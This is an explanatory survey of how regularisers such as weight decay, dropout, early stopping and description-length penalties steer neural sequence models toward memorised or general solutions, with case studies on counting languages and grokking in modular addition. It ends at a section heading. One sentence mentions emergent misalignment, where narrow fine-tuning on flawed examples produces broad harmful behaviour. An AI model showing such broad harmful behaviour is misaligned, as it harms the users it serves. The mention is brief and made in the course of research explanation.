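# How regularisation shapes what neural sequence models learn: theories and evidence

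## What a regulariser does and why it matters which solution is learned

Regularisation means changing how a statistical model is trained so that training favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Common forms in neural networks are penalising large weights, adding random noise during training, stopping training early, and penalising movement away from an existing model. Textbooks usually present regularisation as protection against overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data and does worse on new data. In sequence models, which include today's large language models, regularisation also helps determine which solution training reaches. Many solutions fit the same training text, and they can behave alike on familiar inputs but very differently on unfamiliar ones.

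A sequence model reads a series of symbols, such as letters or words, and gives a probability to each symbol that could come next. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, so that the symbols that did come next receive higher probability. The usual measure of failure is cross-entropy loss, the average over N predictions of the negative logarithm of the probability on the right symbol:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ)

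A prediction that gives the right symbol a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that gives it 99% adds 0.01. The loss can approach zero but never reach it. Even when every prediction is right, larger weights can make the probabilities more extreme and lower the loss a little further, so without a regulariser the weights may keep growing indefinitely.

### A lookup table and a rule

A model could be trained on strings of eight 0s and 1s, each followed by the symbol E if the number of 1s is even and O if it is odd. There are 256 such strings, and the training set holds 128 of them, picked at random. One setting of the weights could implement a lookup table, with 128 stored answers and E as the default for everything else. Another could implement the rule by switching an internal signal back and forth at each 1. Both are right on every training string, so both bring the training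 loss close to zero and the loss cannot distinguish them. On the other 128 strings, the rule is always right and the table is right about half the time.

Real networks are large enough to store the table. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures in ten classes, that is about 103,000 weights. They then trained a network with 1.6 million weights on those pictures after replacing every label with a random one. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.8% on new pictures, which is chance level. With the true labels and no explicit regulariser, the same network again reached 100% in training, but 86% on new pictures. Adding weight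 decay changed its accuracy on new pictures by only 0.3 of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisers are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data. The training procedure must already have some other tendency to favour solutions that generalise, called an implicit bias.

Weight decay may still matter more than that result suggests, because the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. A regulariser can leave the score on such a test almost unchanged while changing how the network handles other kinds of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every accepted training string had equal numbers of opening and closing marks and was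 properly nested. Every rejected string met neither condition. A network could therefore learn either to count or to check nesting, and both rules would fit the training data equally well. All 270 scored at least 99% on new strings of the same sort. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing marks but were not properly nested, such as "))((())(". Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as pure counting requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them.

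Weight decay had a large effect on this split. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without it, 18 classified the odd strings by their first symbol alone, though they did not do this on ordinary strings. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay counted. Weight decay strengthened the preference for nesting in two-layer networks and the preference for counting in three-layer networks. So it made behaviour more systematic, but the rule it favoured depended on the network's depth. Any theory that regularisers select "the simplest rule" has to explain why that rule changes with the number of layers.

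Training data also influence which solution a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a task in which a shortcut based on position gives a transformer 100% training accuracy but fails on sequences with a different layout, and proves that sufficiently varied training data steer the network away from the shortcut. Grokking and emergent misalignment also involve training data that more than one solution can fit. In grokking, a network suddenly starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples produces broad harmful behaviour, although a narrower change would also have fitted those examples.

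### Penalties on the weights

The L2 penalty adds a cost proportional to the squared parameter norm, the sum of the squares of all the weights:

L(θ) + (a/2)‖θ‖²

The constant a sets its strength. Plain gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss, by an amount proportional to a step size s (also called the learning rate). The slope of the penalty is aθ, so each step becomes

θ ← (1 − sa)θ − s∇L(θ)

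With an L2 penalty, each step first shrinks every weight by the fraction sa and then moves it to reduce the loss. Weight decay shrinks the weights directly, by a fraction sλ at each step, without adding anything to the loss. Under plain gradient descent with a = λ, the two methods are identical, which is why many software libraries came to use one name for both.

Language models, however, train with adaptive optimisers. The best known, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. Its step is

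θ ← θ − s · m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with habitually large gradients thus has its steps scaled down. If the loss contains an L2 penalty, the term aθ enters the averages along with everything else, and Adam scales it down too. Suppose that two weights both equal 1, that a is 0.1, and that their gradients have typical sizes of 10 and 1. The penalty pulls the first weight towards zero by about 0.01s per step and the second by about 0.1s. The weight with the larger gradients shrinks ten times more slowly, for no reason to do with its size.

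Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, identified this problem and proposed AdamW, which keeps the shrinking outside the scaled step:

θ ← θ − s · m/(√v + ε) − sλθ

With λ = 0.1, both weights in the example now shrink by 0.1s. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimiser scales weights differently, no value of a makes the L2 penalty equivalent to weight decay. In their image-classification experiments, replacing the L2 penalty with weight decay cut Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms. It also made the best decay setting less dependent on the learning rate. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), AdamW has since become the usual optimiser for language models, usually with λ = 0.1.

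A theorem about the L2 penalty does not automatically apply to a language model trained with AdamW's weight decay. Adam's scaling factors change at every step, so AdamW does not minimise any single penalised loss. If the factors stayed fixed, it would minimise a loss that penalises weights with large gradients more heavily.

### Noise, and a penalty on outputs

Dropout leaves the weights alone and disturbs the signals that pass between them. For each internal signal h, with dropout probability δ, training uses

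0 with probability δ, and h/(1 − δ) otherwise

The division keeps the average equal to h, and after training the network runs without the noise. In simple models the effect of dropout reduces to a penalty that one can write down. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived it for logistic regression, a one-layer classifier with weights βⱼ and input features xᵢⱼ. To a good approximation the noise adds

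½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² βⱼ²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. This resembles an L2 penalty with a different price for each weight. A large weight costs nothing on examples where its feature is absent, and little on examples where the prediction is already confident. Dropout should therefore suit features that are rare but informative. In a simulation that Wager and colleagues built to test this, accuracy on examples containing such features was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty.

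The KL penalty applies to what a model outputs. It requires a reference model, usually the one from which further training starts. If the reference gives the possible outputs y probabilities q(y) and the model in training gives them p(y), the added cost is

β · Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) )

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If the reference splits two answers 50–50 and the new model splits them 90–10, the divergence is 0.37. The weights can change a lot without increasing the penalty, as long as the outputs stay the same. The penalty acts only on the inputs for which training computes it, and constrains behaviour on other inputs only indirectly, if at all.

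### Early stopping as a hidden penalty

Early stopping has no formula of its own. Training simply ends while the training loss is still falling, typically when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Its connection with the L2 penalty is easiest to see for a single weight w whose loss is a parabola with its minimum at c:

L(w) = ½h(w − c)²

The curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises on either side, and so how strongly the data determine this weight. With an L2 penalty of strength a, the minimum lies where h(w − c) + aw = 0, which gives

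w = c · h/(h + a)

The penalty keeps the fraction h/(h + a) of the optimum. Gradient descent without a penalty, starting from zero, takes the step w ← w − sh(w − c). Each step multiplies the remaining distance to c by (1 − sh), so after t steps

w = c · [1 − (1 − sh)ᵗ]

When h is small, the first fraction is close to h/a and the second close to sth. They agree if a = 1/(st). More steps, or larger ones, correspond to a weaker penalty. With s = 0.1 and t = 10, the matching penalty is a = 1:

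| Curvature h | Kept by the L2 penalty | Kept by early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 83% | 99.9% |

Both methods shrink weights that the data barely determine and largely preserve those the data determine strongly, but early stopping separates the two more sharply. The L2 penalty that would exactly reproduce the stopped weight is h/((1 − sh)⁻ᵗ − 1), which is about 1 in the flattest direction of the table and 0.54 at h = 1. With many weights, the same calculation applies to each principal direction of the loss surface separately. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, for linear regression with very small steps, the expected error of the stopped solution is never more than 1.69 times that of the matched L2 solution. When both are tuned optimally, the ratio,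 averaged over possible true weights, is between 1 and 1.22.

One of the two methods can also make the other redundant. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) reports that, in a simulated regression with 40 examples and 100 weights, early stopping helped only when the L2 penalty was below a certain strength.

The match between early stopping and an L2 penalty is looser for cross-entropy loss, which is not quadratic. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared the solutions that gradient descent passes through with those of an L2 penalty of varying strength. For a broad class of smooth, bowl-shaped losses, matched solutions have norms within a factor of 0.585 to 3.415 of each other and directions at most 45 degrees apart. They also showed that, with noisy labels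 and more weights than examples, stopping at a well-chosen time brings the loss on new data towards the best achievable value as the amount of training data grows. Training forever sends both the norm and the loss on new data to infinity. None of these theorems covers deep networks, whose loss surfaces are not bowl-shaped. The theorems suggest what to expect from deep networks, but experiments have to test whether it holds.

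### Five explanations and how to test them

Researchers have offered several accounts of why training with a given regulariser reaches one solution and not another. Most can be made to fit a known result, so a prediction fixed before the training run is stronger evidence than an explanation afterwards. An intervention that changes only the supposed cause is better still. Measurements inside the network also help, but in the parentheses experiment they identified components that predicted the behaviour without producing it. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier positions, whose activity tracked nesting violations on ordinary strings. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the odd strings. Yet when the researchers flattened the attention in these networks, those with the most common type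 of nesting head followed the nesting rule more often.

One theory is that training settles on the fitting solution with the smallest parameter norm, either because of an explicit penalty or because gradient descent has that bias anyway. The second claim has been proved for linear models trained from zero, and Zhang and colleagues used that result to illustrate implicit bias. A good test of the theory is to measure the norm each rival solution needs to reach the same loss, then predict from those norms which one training will learn. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) provides a counterexample from image classification. Training runs that ended with the same norm and the same training loss, but began with different learning rates, had different test errors, so norm alone did not determine the outcome, at least in that setting.

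**Robustness to noise.** On this account, a regulariser favours the solution whose outputs change least when its internal signals are disturbed, which makes it the natural account of dropout. Evidence for it would be a measured drop in that sensitivity, together with an experiment that varies the noise itself. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, varied the noise in small language models. Averaging each update over many random dropout patterns made the updates less noisy without changing the expected loss, and performance on held-out text fell. Adding noise back restored it. Part of the benefit of dropout therefore came from the randomness of the updates rather than from the penalty that dropout adds to the expected loss.

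**The path and length of training.** Networks may learn some solutions sooner than others, so the result can depend on the starting weights and on when training ends. To test this directly, researchers vary only the stopping point or the initialisation scale and check whether the solution changes as predicted. They can also examine copies of the network saved during training to see how its internal workings change. In the parentheses experiment, networks that ended up checking nesting often settled on that rule long after they had mastered the training strings, so stopping earlier would have produced different behaviour.

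**Control of step size and averaging.** Adam's steps have a roughly constant size, so weight decay, by keeping the weights small, makes each step larger relative to the weights. It also shrinks old updates, so that with learning rate s and decay coefficient λ, only a fraction (1 − sλ)ᵏ of an update remains after k further steps. The final weights are in effect an average over roughly the last 1/(sλ) steps, or 10,000 steps for s = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. If weight decay does nothing else, training without it on a suitably altered learning-rate schedule should give the same result, which an experiment can test directly.

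**Shortest description.** On this account, the solution that generalises best should be the one that needs the fewest bits in total to write down the model and to encode the data with its help. A lookup table grows with every example it stores, while a rule stays the same length, so the rule should give the smaller total once there are enough data. Correctly predicting the amount of data at which the network switches from table to rule would support the account. So would showing that replacing a norm penalty with a penalty on description length changes the solution as predicted. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that description length depends on the encoding, so a different encoding can make a short model long. They make the same objection to norms, which depend on how the network is parametrised. They know of no theorem that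 ties either property of an individual model to good generalisation without further assumptions. Some published guarantees for compressible models seem to do so, but they are informative only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which depends on the task. A fair test therefore has to fix the encoding before training and compare the rival solutions on a task where both are known.

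## Learning to count: weight penalties against description length

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. It is a useful test for regularisers because researchers can build a correct network by hand and then check whether a given penalty ranks it above competing networks.

During the a's, a network predicting the next symbol can only assign probabilities, since either another a or the first b could follow. After the first b, every symbol is predictable, because the b's continue until their number matches the a's and an end marker follows. To generalise perfectly, the network must give the right probabilities for every n, the number of a's. A lookup table can't do that because n has no upper limit, so the network has to count.

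### How an LSTM can hold a count

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries a set of memory values from each symbol to the next. It updates each value c by

c ← f · c + i · g

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change g lies between −1 and 1. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes how these values can make c an exact counter. If f and i both equal 1, and g is +1 for every a and −1 for every b, then c is the number of unmatched a's, and the string should end when c returns to zero.

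The hard part is keeping the gates at 1. Their values are outputs of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gets close to 1 only when its input x is large. An input of 4 gives 0.982, while an input of 127 gives a value so close to 1 that a computer stores it as 1. Exact counting therefore requires large weights.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings with n up to 100, and it stayed correct up to n = 256 before its count drifted. They illustrate the drift with a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 20 of each, the counter is at 0.2, which a network can still treat as zero. After 100 of each, it is at 1, as if one a were still unmatched. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) rarely found saturated gates in LSTMs trained in the ordinary way.

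### The exact network under the usual objectives

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM with three memory values whose predictions are correct for every n, and asked whether it is an optimum of the usual training objectives. Thirteen of its weights are 127 or −127, three are 254, and most of the rest are zero.

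They then trained 3,360 networks of the same shape, covering every combination of four training-set sizes, five random seeds, two ways of drawing the initial weights, four dropout settings, three early-stopping settings and seven penalty settings. The penalty settings were no penalty, L1 at three strengths and L2 at three strengths. (An L1 penalty depends on the absolute size of each weight instead of its square.) A random process generated the training strings, adding another a and b with probability 0.7.

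The network with the lowest validation loss had trained on 950 strings, the longest with n = 21. It used early stopping but no dropout or penalty. It was correct up to n = 72, just past the longest validation string (n = 71), and then began to accept strings with one b too few. On all strings up to n = 1,500, it predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly, compared with 100% for the hand-built network.

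The training loss did not favour the exact solution, since cross-entropy was 0.358 for both networks. Under the process that generated the strings, n reaches 73 about five times in a trillion, so errors at that length add almost nothing to the loss. The best network trained without early stopping or a penalty reached a loss of 0.357 by fitting chance patterns in the sample, but its accuracy was only 65%.

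Adding a penalty made the exact network look far worse. The squares of its sixteen large weights sum to about 403,000, compared with about 420 near the best trained network. But the exact network's weights are larger than a counter needs. Replacing 127 and 254 with 20 and 40 would keep the gates within about two billionths of 1 and cut the sum to about 10,000, which is still more than 20 times the trained network's total.

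An exact network would also not stay exact under an L2 penalty. Strings with n up to 21 barely distinguish a gate value of 0.9999 from 1, so the data does almost nothing to counteract the penalty, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero.

### Counting bits instead of size

Lan and colleagues replaced the penalty with a description length. For a network H and training data D, the objective is

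|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the length of the network in bits, and |D:H| is the length of the data given the network, which equals the cross-entropy in bits summed over all symbols.

The code for |H| represents each weight as a sign bit followed by the numerator and denominator of a fraction. Each of these two whole numbers is written as a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits, so that a reader can tell where the number ends. The weight +2/5 becomes 1 for the sign, 11010 for the 2 and 1110101 for the 5, a total of 13 bits. For trained networks, the researchers round each weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000.

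| Weight | Written as | Bits | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100/1 | 19 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 0.4713 | 156/331 | 37 | 0.22 |

A weight of 100 is short to write, but a squared penalty is 45,000 times larger for it than for 0.4713. Under the description-length objective, using 0.4713 instead of 0.5 adds 28 bits, which is worthwhile only if it saves more than 28 bits on the data. A large weight can therefore be simple, and a tiny one can store a great deal of memorised detail if it has enough decimal places.

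On this objective the exact network scored about 3,920 bits, against 5,880 for the best trained one. They fit the data almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference comes from encoding their weights. The researchers also mapped each objective over random two-dimensional slices of weight space around the exact network. Description length was lowest at the exact network, while the L2 objective was lowest at a neighbour with 99.87% accuracy. The slices are weak evidence for description length, because almost any step away from round weights produces long fractions, so an inaccurate network with round weights could also look like an optimum.

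An L2 penalty is also a description length, under a different code. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the penalty corresponds to assuming in advance that the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If likelier values get shorter codes, a weight's code length then grows with its square, and extra decimal places add the same length to every weight's code. So the experiment compares two codes, and the objection that simplicity depends on the encoding applies to both. But the same group had already used the fraction code in a 2021 study, so they did not devise it to give this LSTM an advantage.

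Weight norm and description length can agree. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with every weight a multiple of a fixed step. A small weight then can't hold information in extra digits, and every non-zero weight adds at least a fixed amount to the norm. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest norm of any such network that computes it, raised to a suitable power, grows in proportion to K/log K. This lends some support to the smallest-norm explanation of grokking. But the theorem covers only the network with the smallest norm, in the limit of ever more complex functions, and it does not cover training.

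### Finding exact networks by search

The description-length objective jumps whenever a weight changes from one fraction to another, so it has no usable slope for gradient descent. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm instead. It kept a population of 125,000 networks and repeatedly replaced worse-scoring ones with altered copies of better ones. An alteration could change a weight or an activation function, or add or remove a unit or connection. The description length therefore had to include the network's structure as well as its weights.

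From 500 training strings, the search found a network for aⁿbⁿ with one hidden unit, whose value rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. The researchers proved that its probabilities are correct to within a millionth at every n. They also proved results for all lengths on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ, aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, binary addition and balanced brackets of one kind. The proof for brackets covers which symbols are impossible at each point, but not the exact probabilities of the others. None of the standard recurrent networks they trained for comparison reached 100% on any test set, even though they picked the best of these networks by test score.

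They also ran the same search on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives. When the objective was only to fit the data, the search produced a network with 126 hidden units and 299 connections. Adding an L2 penalty reduced this to 6 units and 33 connections, but the network gave zero probability to some symbols that occurred in the test strings. Because the search method was the same each time, these differences came from the objective.

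The search failed on harder languages. On aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ it reached only 99.9% accuracy. It also failed on strings with two kinds of brackets, which require a network to remember the order in which the brackets opened. The best network it found needed 148,497 bits in total, while an exact network built by hand needed 147,804. The objective correctly ranked the exact network higher, but the search did not find it.

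### Starting from the right answer

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) avoided the search problem by starting from exact networks and testing which regularisers preserved them. The experiments used six languages, including nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a toy fragment of English with relative clauses. In the main experiment, a genetic search could change both the weights and the structure of the network. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

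| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The runs without a penalty still had a cap on network size. The slightly negative figure is possible because the test set is finite.

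When the search could change only the weights, L2 and description length no longer differed on aⁿbⁿ, and both ended 0.1% above the optimum. On the language with two kinds of bracket, L2 still ended 11.2% above the optimum, compared with 0.0% for description length. The test weights each string by its probability, so a counter that fails only on very long strings would barely affect these scores.

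The researchers also continued training with gradient descent on the three languages for which they had suitable exact networks. Test loss rose in every case, and it rose more with L1 or L2 than with no penalty. For the language with one kind of bracket, test loss started 0.8% above the optimum and ended 1.0% above it without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. They tried only one penalty strength, which was high, so a weaker penalty might have raised the loss less.

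Abudy and colleagues conclude that only the description-length objective behaved properly throughout, but their results contain two exceptions. With two kinds of bracket, optimising this objective replaced the exact network of 579 bits with an inexact one of 327 bits, which needed only 9 more bits to encode the training data. Even the shortest exact network they found, at 490 bits, had a higher total description length. At that rate, that network would have the lower total only with about 19 times as much training data. This fits the 2021 result, where the data for the same kind of language took roughly 70 times as many bits and the exact network had the lower total. The second exception was in toy English, where the selected network gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur.

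### Whether the objective is the obstacle

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed a smooth version of the objective for transformers, so that they could be trained on it with gradient descent. They tested it on deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Starting from hand-set weights, the network had a description length of about 870 bits and classified every longer test string correctly. Starting from random weights, it ended at 2.8 million bits and 60.4% accuracy on those strings, barely better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The objective correctly favoured the first solution, but gradient descent did not find it from random weights.

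Changing the training data may be an easier route. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that read and write on an external grid, using records of each step of a correct procedure. Gradient descent with an ordinary squared-error loss, on only 25 records of adding binary numbers of up to three digits, produced networks that added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Standard recurrent networks gave similar results in the same set-up. These records contain far more information than finished strings do, so the result does not contradict the findings on aⁿbⁿ, but it is evidence against the broader claim by Lan and colleagues that failures of this kind are inherent in current training objectives.

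The counting experiments all use tiny networks, and evidence from larger ones is indirect. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers and found a correlation above 0.9 between generalisation error and a description-length measure computed from the training run. This correlation does not show that minimising the measure would improve a network.

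Approximate counting may also be good enough. Weiss and colleagues suggest that unbounded counting could matter for tracking brackets in written-out sentence structures, but counting to a few dozen would probably be enough for that. Abudy and colleagues reply that following a rule with some noise is different from having the wrong rule. By that standard, the best trained LSTM of 2024 looks like a noisy counter. One of its memory values rose with the a's and fell with the b's, and the network was still correct at more than three times the largest n in its training set.

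## Modular addition: why weight decay favours the general rule

Weight decay helps small transformers trained on modular addition replace memorised answers with a rule that works for every sum. In the counting task, by contrast, an L2 penalty pushed networks away from the exact solution, because exact counting needs large weights.

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p, as a clock does with hours. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains on only some of them. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. Testing it on the remaining pairs shows whether it has memorised answers or found the rule.

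### Fitting first, generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

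That run used no weight decay, but most of their experiments used AdamW with a decay of 1, ten times the usual value for language models. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Decay towards the starting weights also helped, though less than decay towards zero. Smaller training sets lengthened the delay. When the network trained on 25–30% of the table, each further 1% cut in training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

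### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule such a network learns in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, and examined its weights and internal signals. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Full turns leave an angle unchanged, so adding the angles automatically gives the remainder.

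The first layer converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the output layer then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for all others.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn (140°) and 50 at 22/113 (70°), so their sum points to 66/113 (210°). The number 37 also sits at 66/113 and scores 1. But 45 sits at 65/113 and scores 0.998, so one frequency barely separates the two. Adding the scores from all five, with equal weight, separates them clearly:

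| Proposed answer to 100 + 50 | Score at frequency 14 | Total over five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

Interventions confirmed that the network relies on this method. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's outputs, its loss fell by 70%. When they instead blocked the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that uniform guessing gives.

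They then traced the method through training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the training sums. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method grew, but the loss on unseen sums stayed high. The memorised answers faded between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and test accuracy jumped only then. The sum of the squared weights fell during both of the later phases, which suggested that weight decay was the cause. In a run without decay, the rotation method did not appear to form.

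### Two circuits competing for norm

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this observation into a theory. The theory starts from the cross-entropy loss plus an L2 penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖². A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Once every training answer is right, enlarging the logits lowers the cross-entropy but raises the penalty, and training settles where the two effects balance.

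Suppose the network contains two circuits, parts that each carry out one identifiable computation. One has memorised the training answers and the other applies the general rule. Both give the right answers in training, and the network adds their logits together. If the general circuit needs less parameter norm to produce the same logits, the network can rely more on it and less on the memorising circuit, which lowers the weight decay penalty without changing the cross-entropy. The total loss can therefore keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Varma and colleagues call the circuit that needs less norm the more efficient one.

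On this theory, grokking has three conditions:

1. The general circuit works on unseen inputs, and the memorising circuit does not.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. Training learns the general circuit more slowly.

To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed answer tables in place of real circuits. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. At equal strength, the general table had a norm of 1 and the memorising table a norm of 2. Each strength was the product of two trained numbers. Each number's gradient is proportional to the other number, so a small starting value makes the strength grow slowly. The starting value was 0.005 for the general table and 1 for the memorising table.

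With all three conditions in place, the general table began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising one, so the test loss fell late. When the researchers removed the second condition by raising the general table's norm to 4, that table never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they removed the third by giving both tables the same starting value, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

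The less efficient circuit does not have to disappear completely. With the simulation's settings, the penalty is lowest when the general table is eight times as strong as the memorising one. Varma and colleagues proved that the more efficient circuit takes over entirely only if logits grow at least as fast as the square of the weights. The simulation cannot show that real networks meet the three conditions, because the researchers set the norms and learning speeds by hand.

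### A critical number of examples

Each added sum raises the norm that a memorising circuit needs to keep its logits equally large, but not the norm that the general circuit needs. The general circuit should therefore be less efficient than the memorising one with a handful of examples and more efficient with thousands, just as a rule has a shorter description than a lookup table only when there are enough data. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

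If P_mem(N) is the norm needed to memorise N examples and P_gen the norm needed for the rule, the two penalties are

(α/2) P_mem(N)² and (α/2) P_gen²

The factor α is the same in both, so it does not affect which is smaller. The critical size should therefore be the same for weak and strong decay, although stronger decay may make the change happen sooner. Because α also affects how large the logits end up, this assumes that both circuits need extra norm at the same rate as each other when their logits grow.

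The theory also predicts that if a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, weight decay will favour memorising and accuracy on unseen sums will collapse. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Close to the critical size, the network might keep a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly, which they call semi-grokking. This outcome is possible under the theory but not certain, since one circuit could also replace the other completely.

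### Testing for relapse and partial generalisation

Varma and colleagues first measured efficiency as the norm a network needed to produce a given logit. They trained networks on random answers to get ones that could only memorise. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks with more than 95% of their output in the rotation pattern. As predicted, the norm needed rose with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the rule-only networks. It also varied considerably between random starting points.

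For the relapse test, the researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 sums, with ten runs at each of seven subset sizes. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed sums fell to nearly zero, and the change from high to low accuracy across subset sizes was sharp. At each size, accuracy was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. The researchers repeated the test on nine other tasks, and in most of them the turning point did not depend on decay strength either. Removing examples alone caused the relapse, so new material did not overwrite the rule. This test is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the predictions were specific and nobody had reported the effect before.

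Partial generalisation was harder to find. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six showed it clearly at the end of training, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling test accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. For example, a network trained on 1,532 sums remained at about 55% for ten million epochs before it reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the clear cases would also have generalised fully with longer training, so the 83% may have been a long pause rather than a stable mixture.

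Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical size is an oversimplification, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. Networks that had relapsed reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy.

Earlier experiments by Nanda and colleagues also complicate the claim that decay strength does not affect the critical size. When trained on 30% of the sums modulo 53 (about 840), their networks never generalised at a decay of 1 but did at a decay of 5. They suggested that so few sums are easy to memorise, so only strong decay favours the rule. However, the runs at a decay of 1 may have been too short. With 20% of the sums modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation in 40,000 epochs, whereas the network trained on 1,532 sums, or 12%, needed about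 18 million.

### When decay becomes too strong

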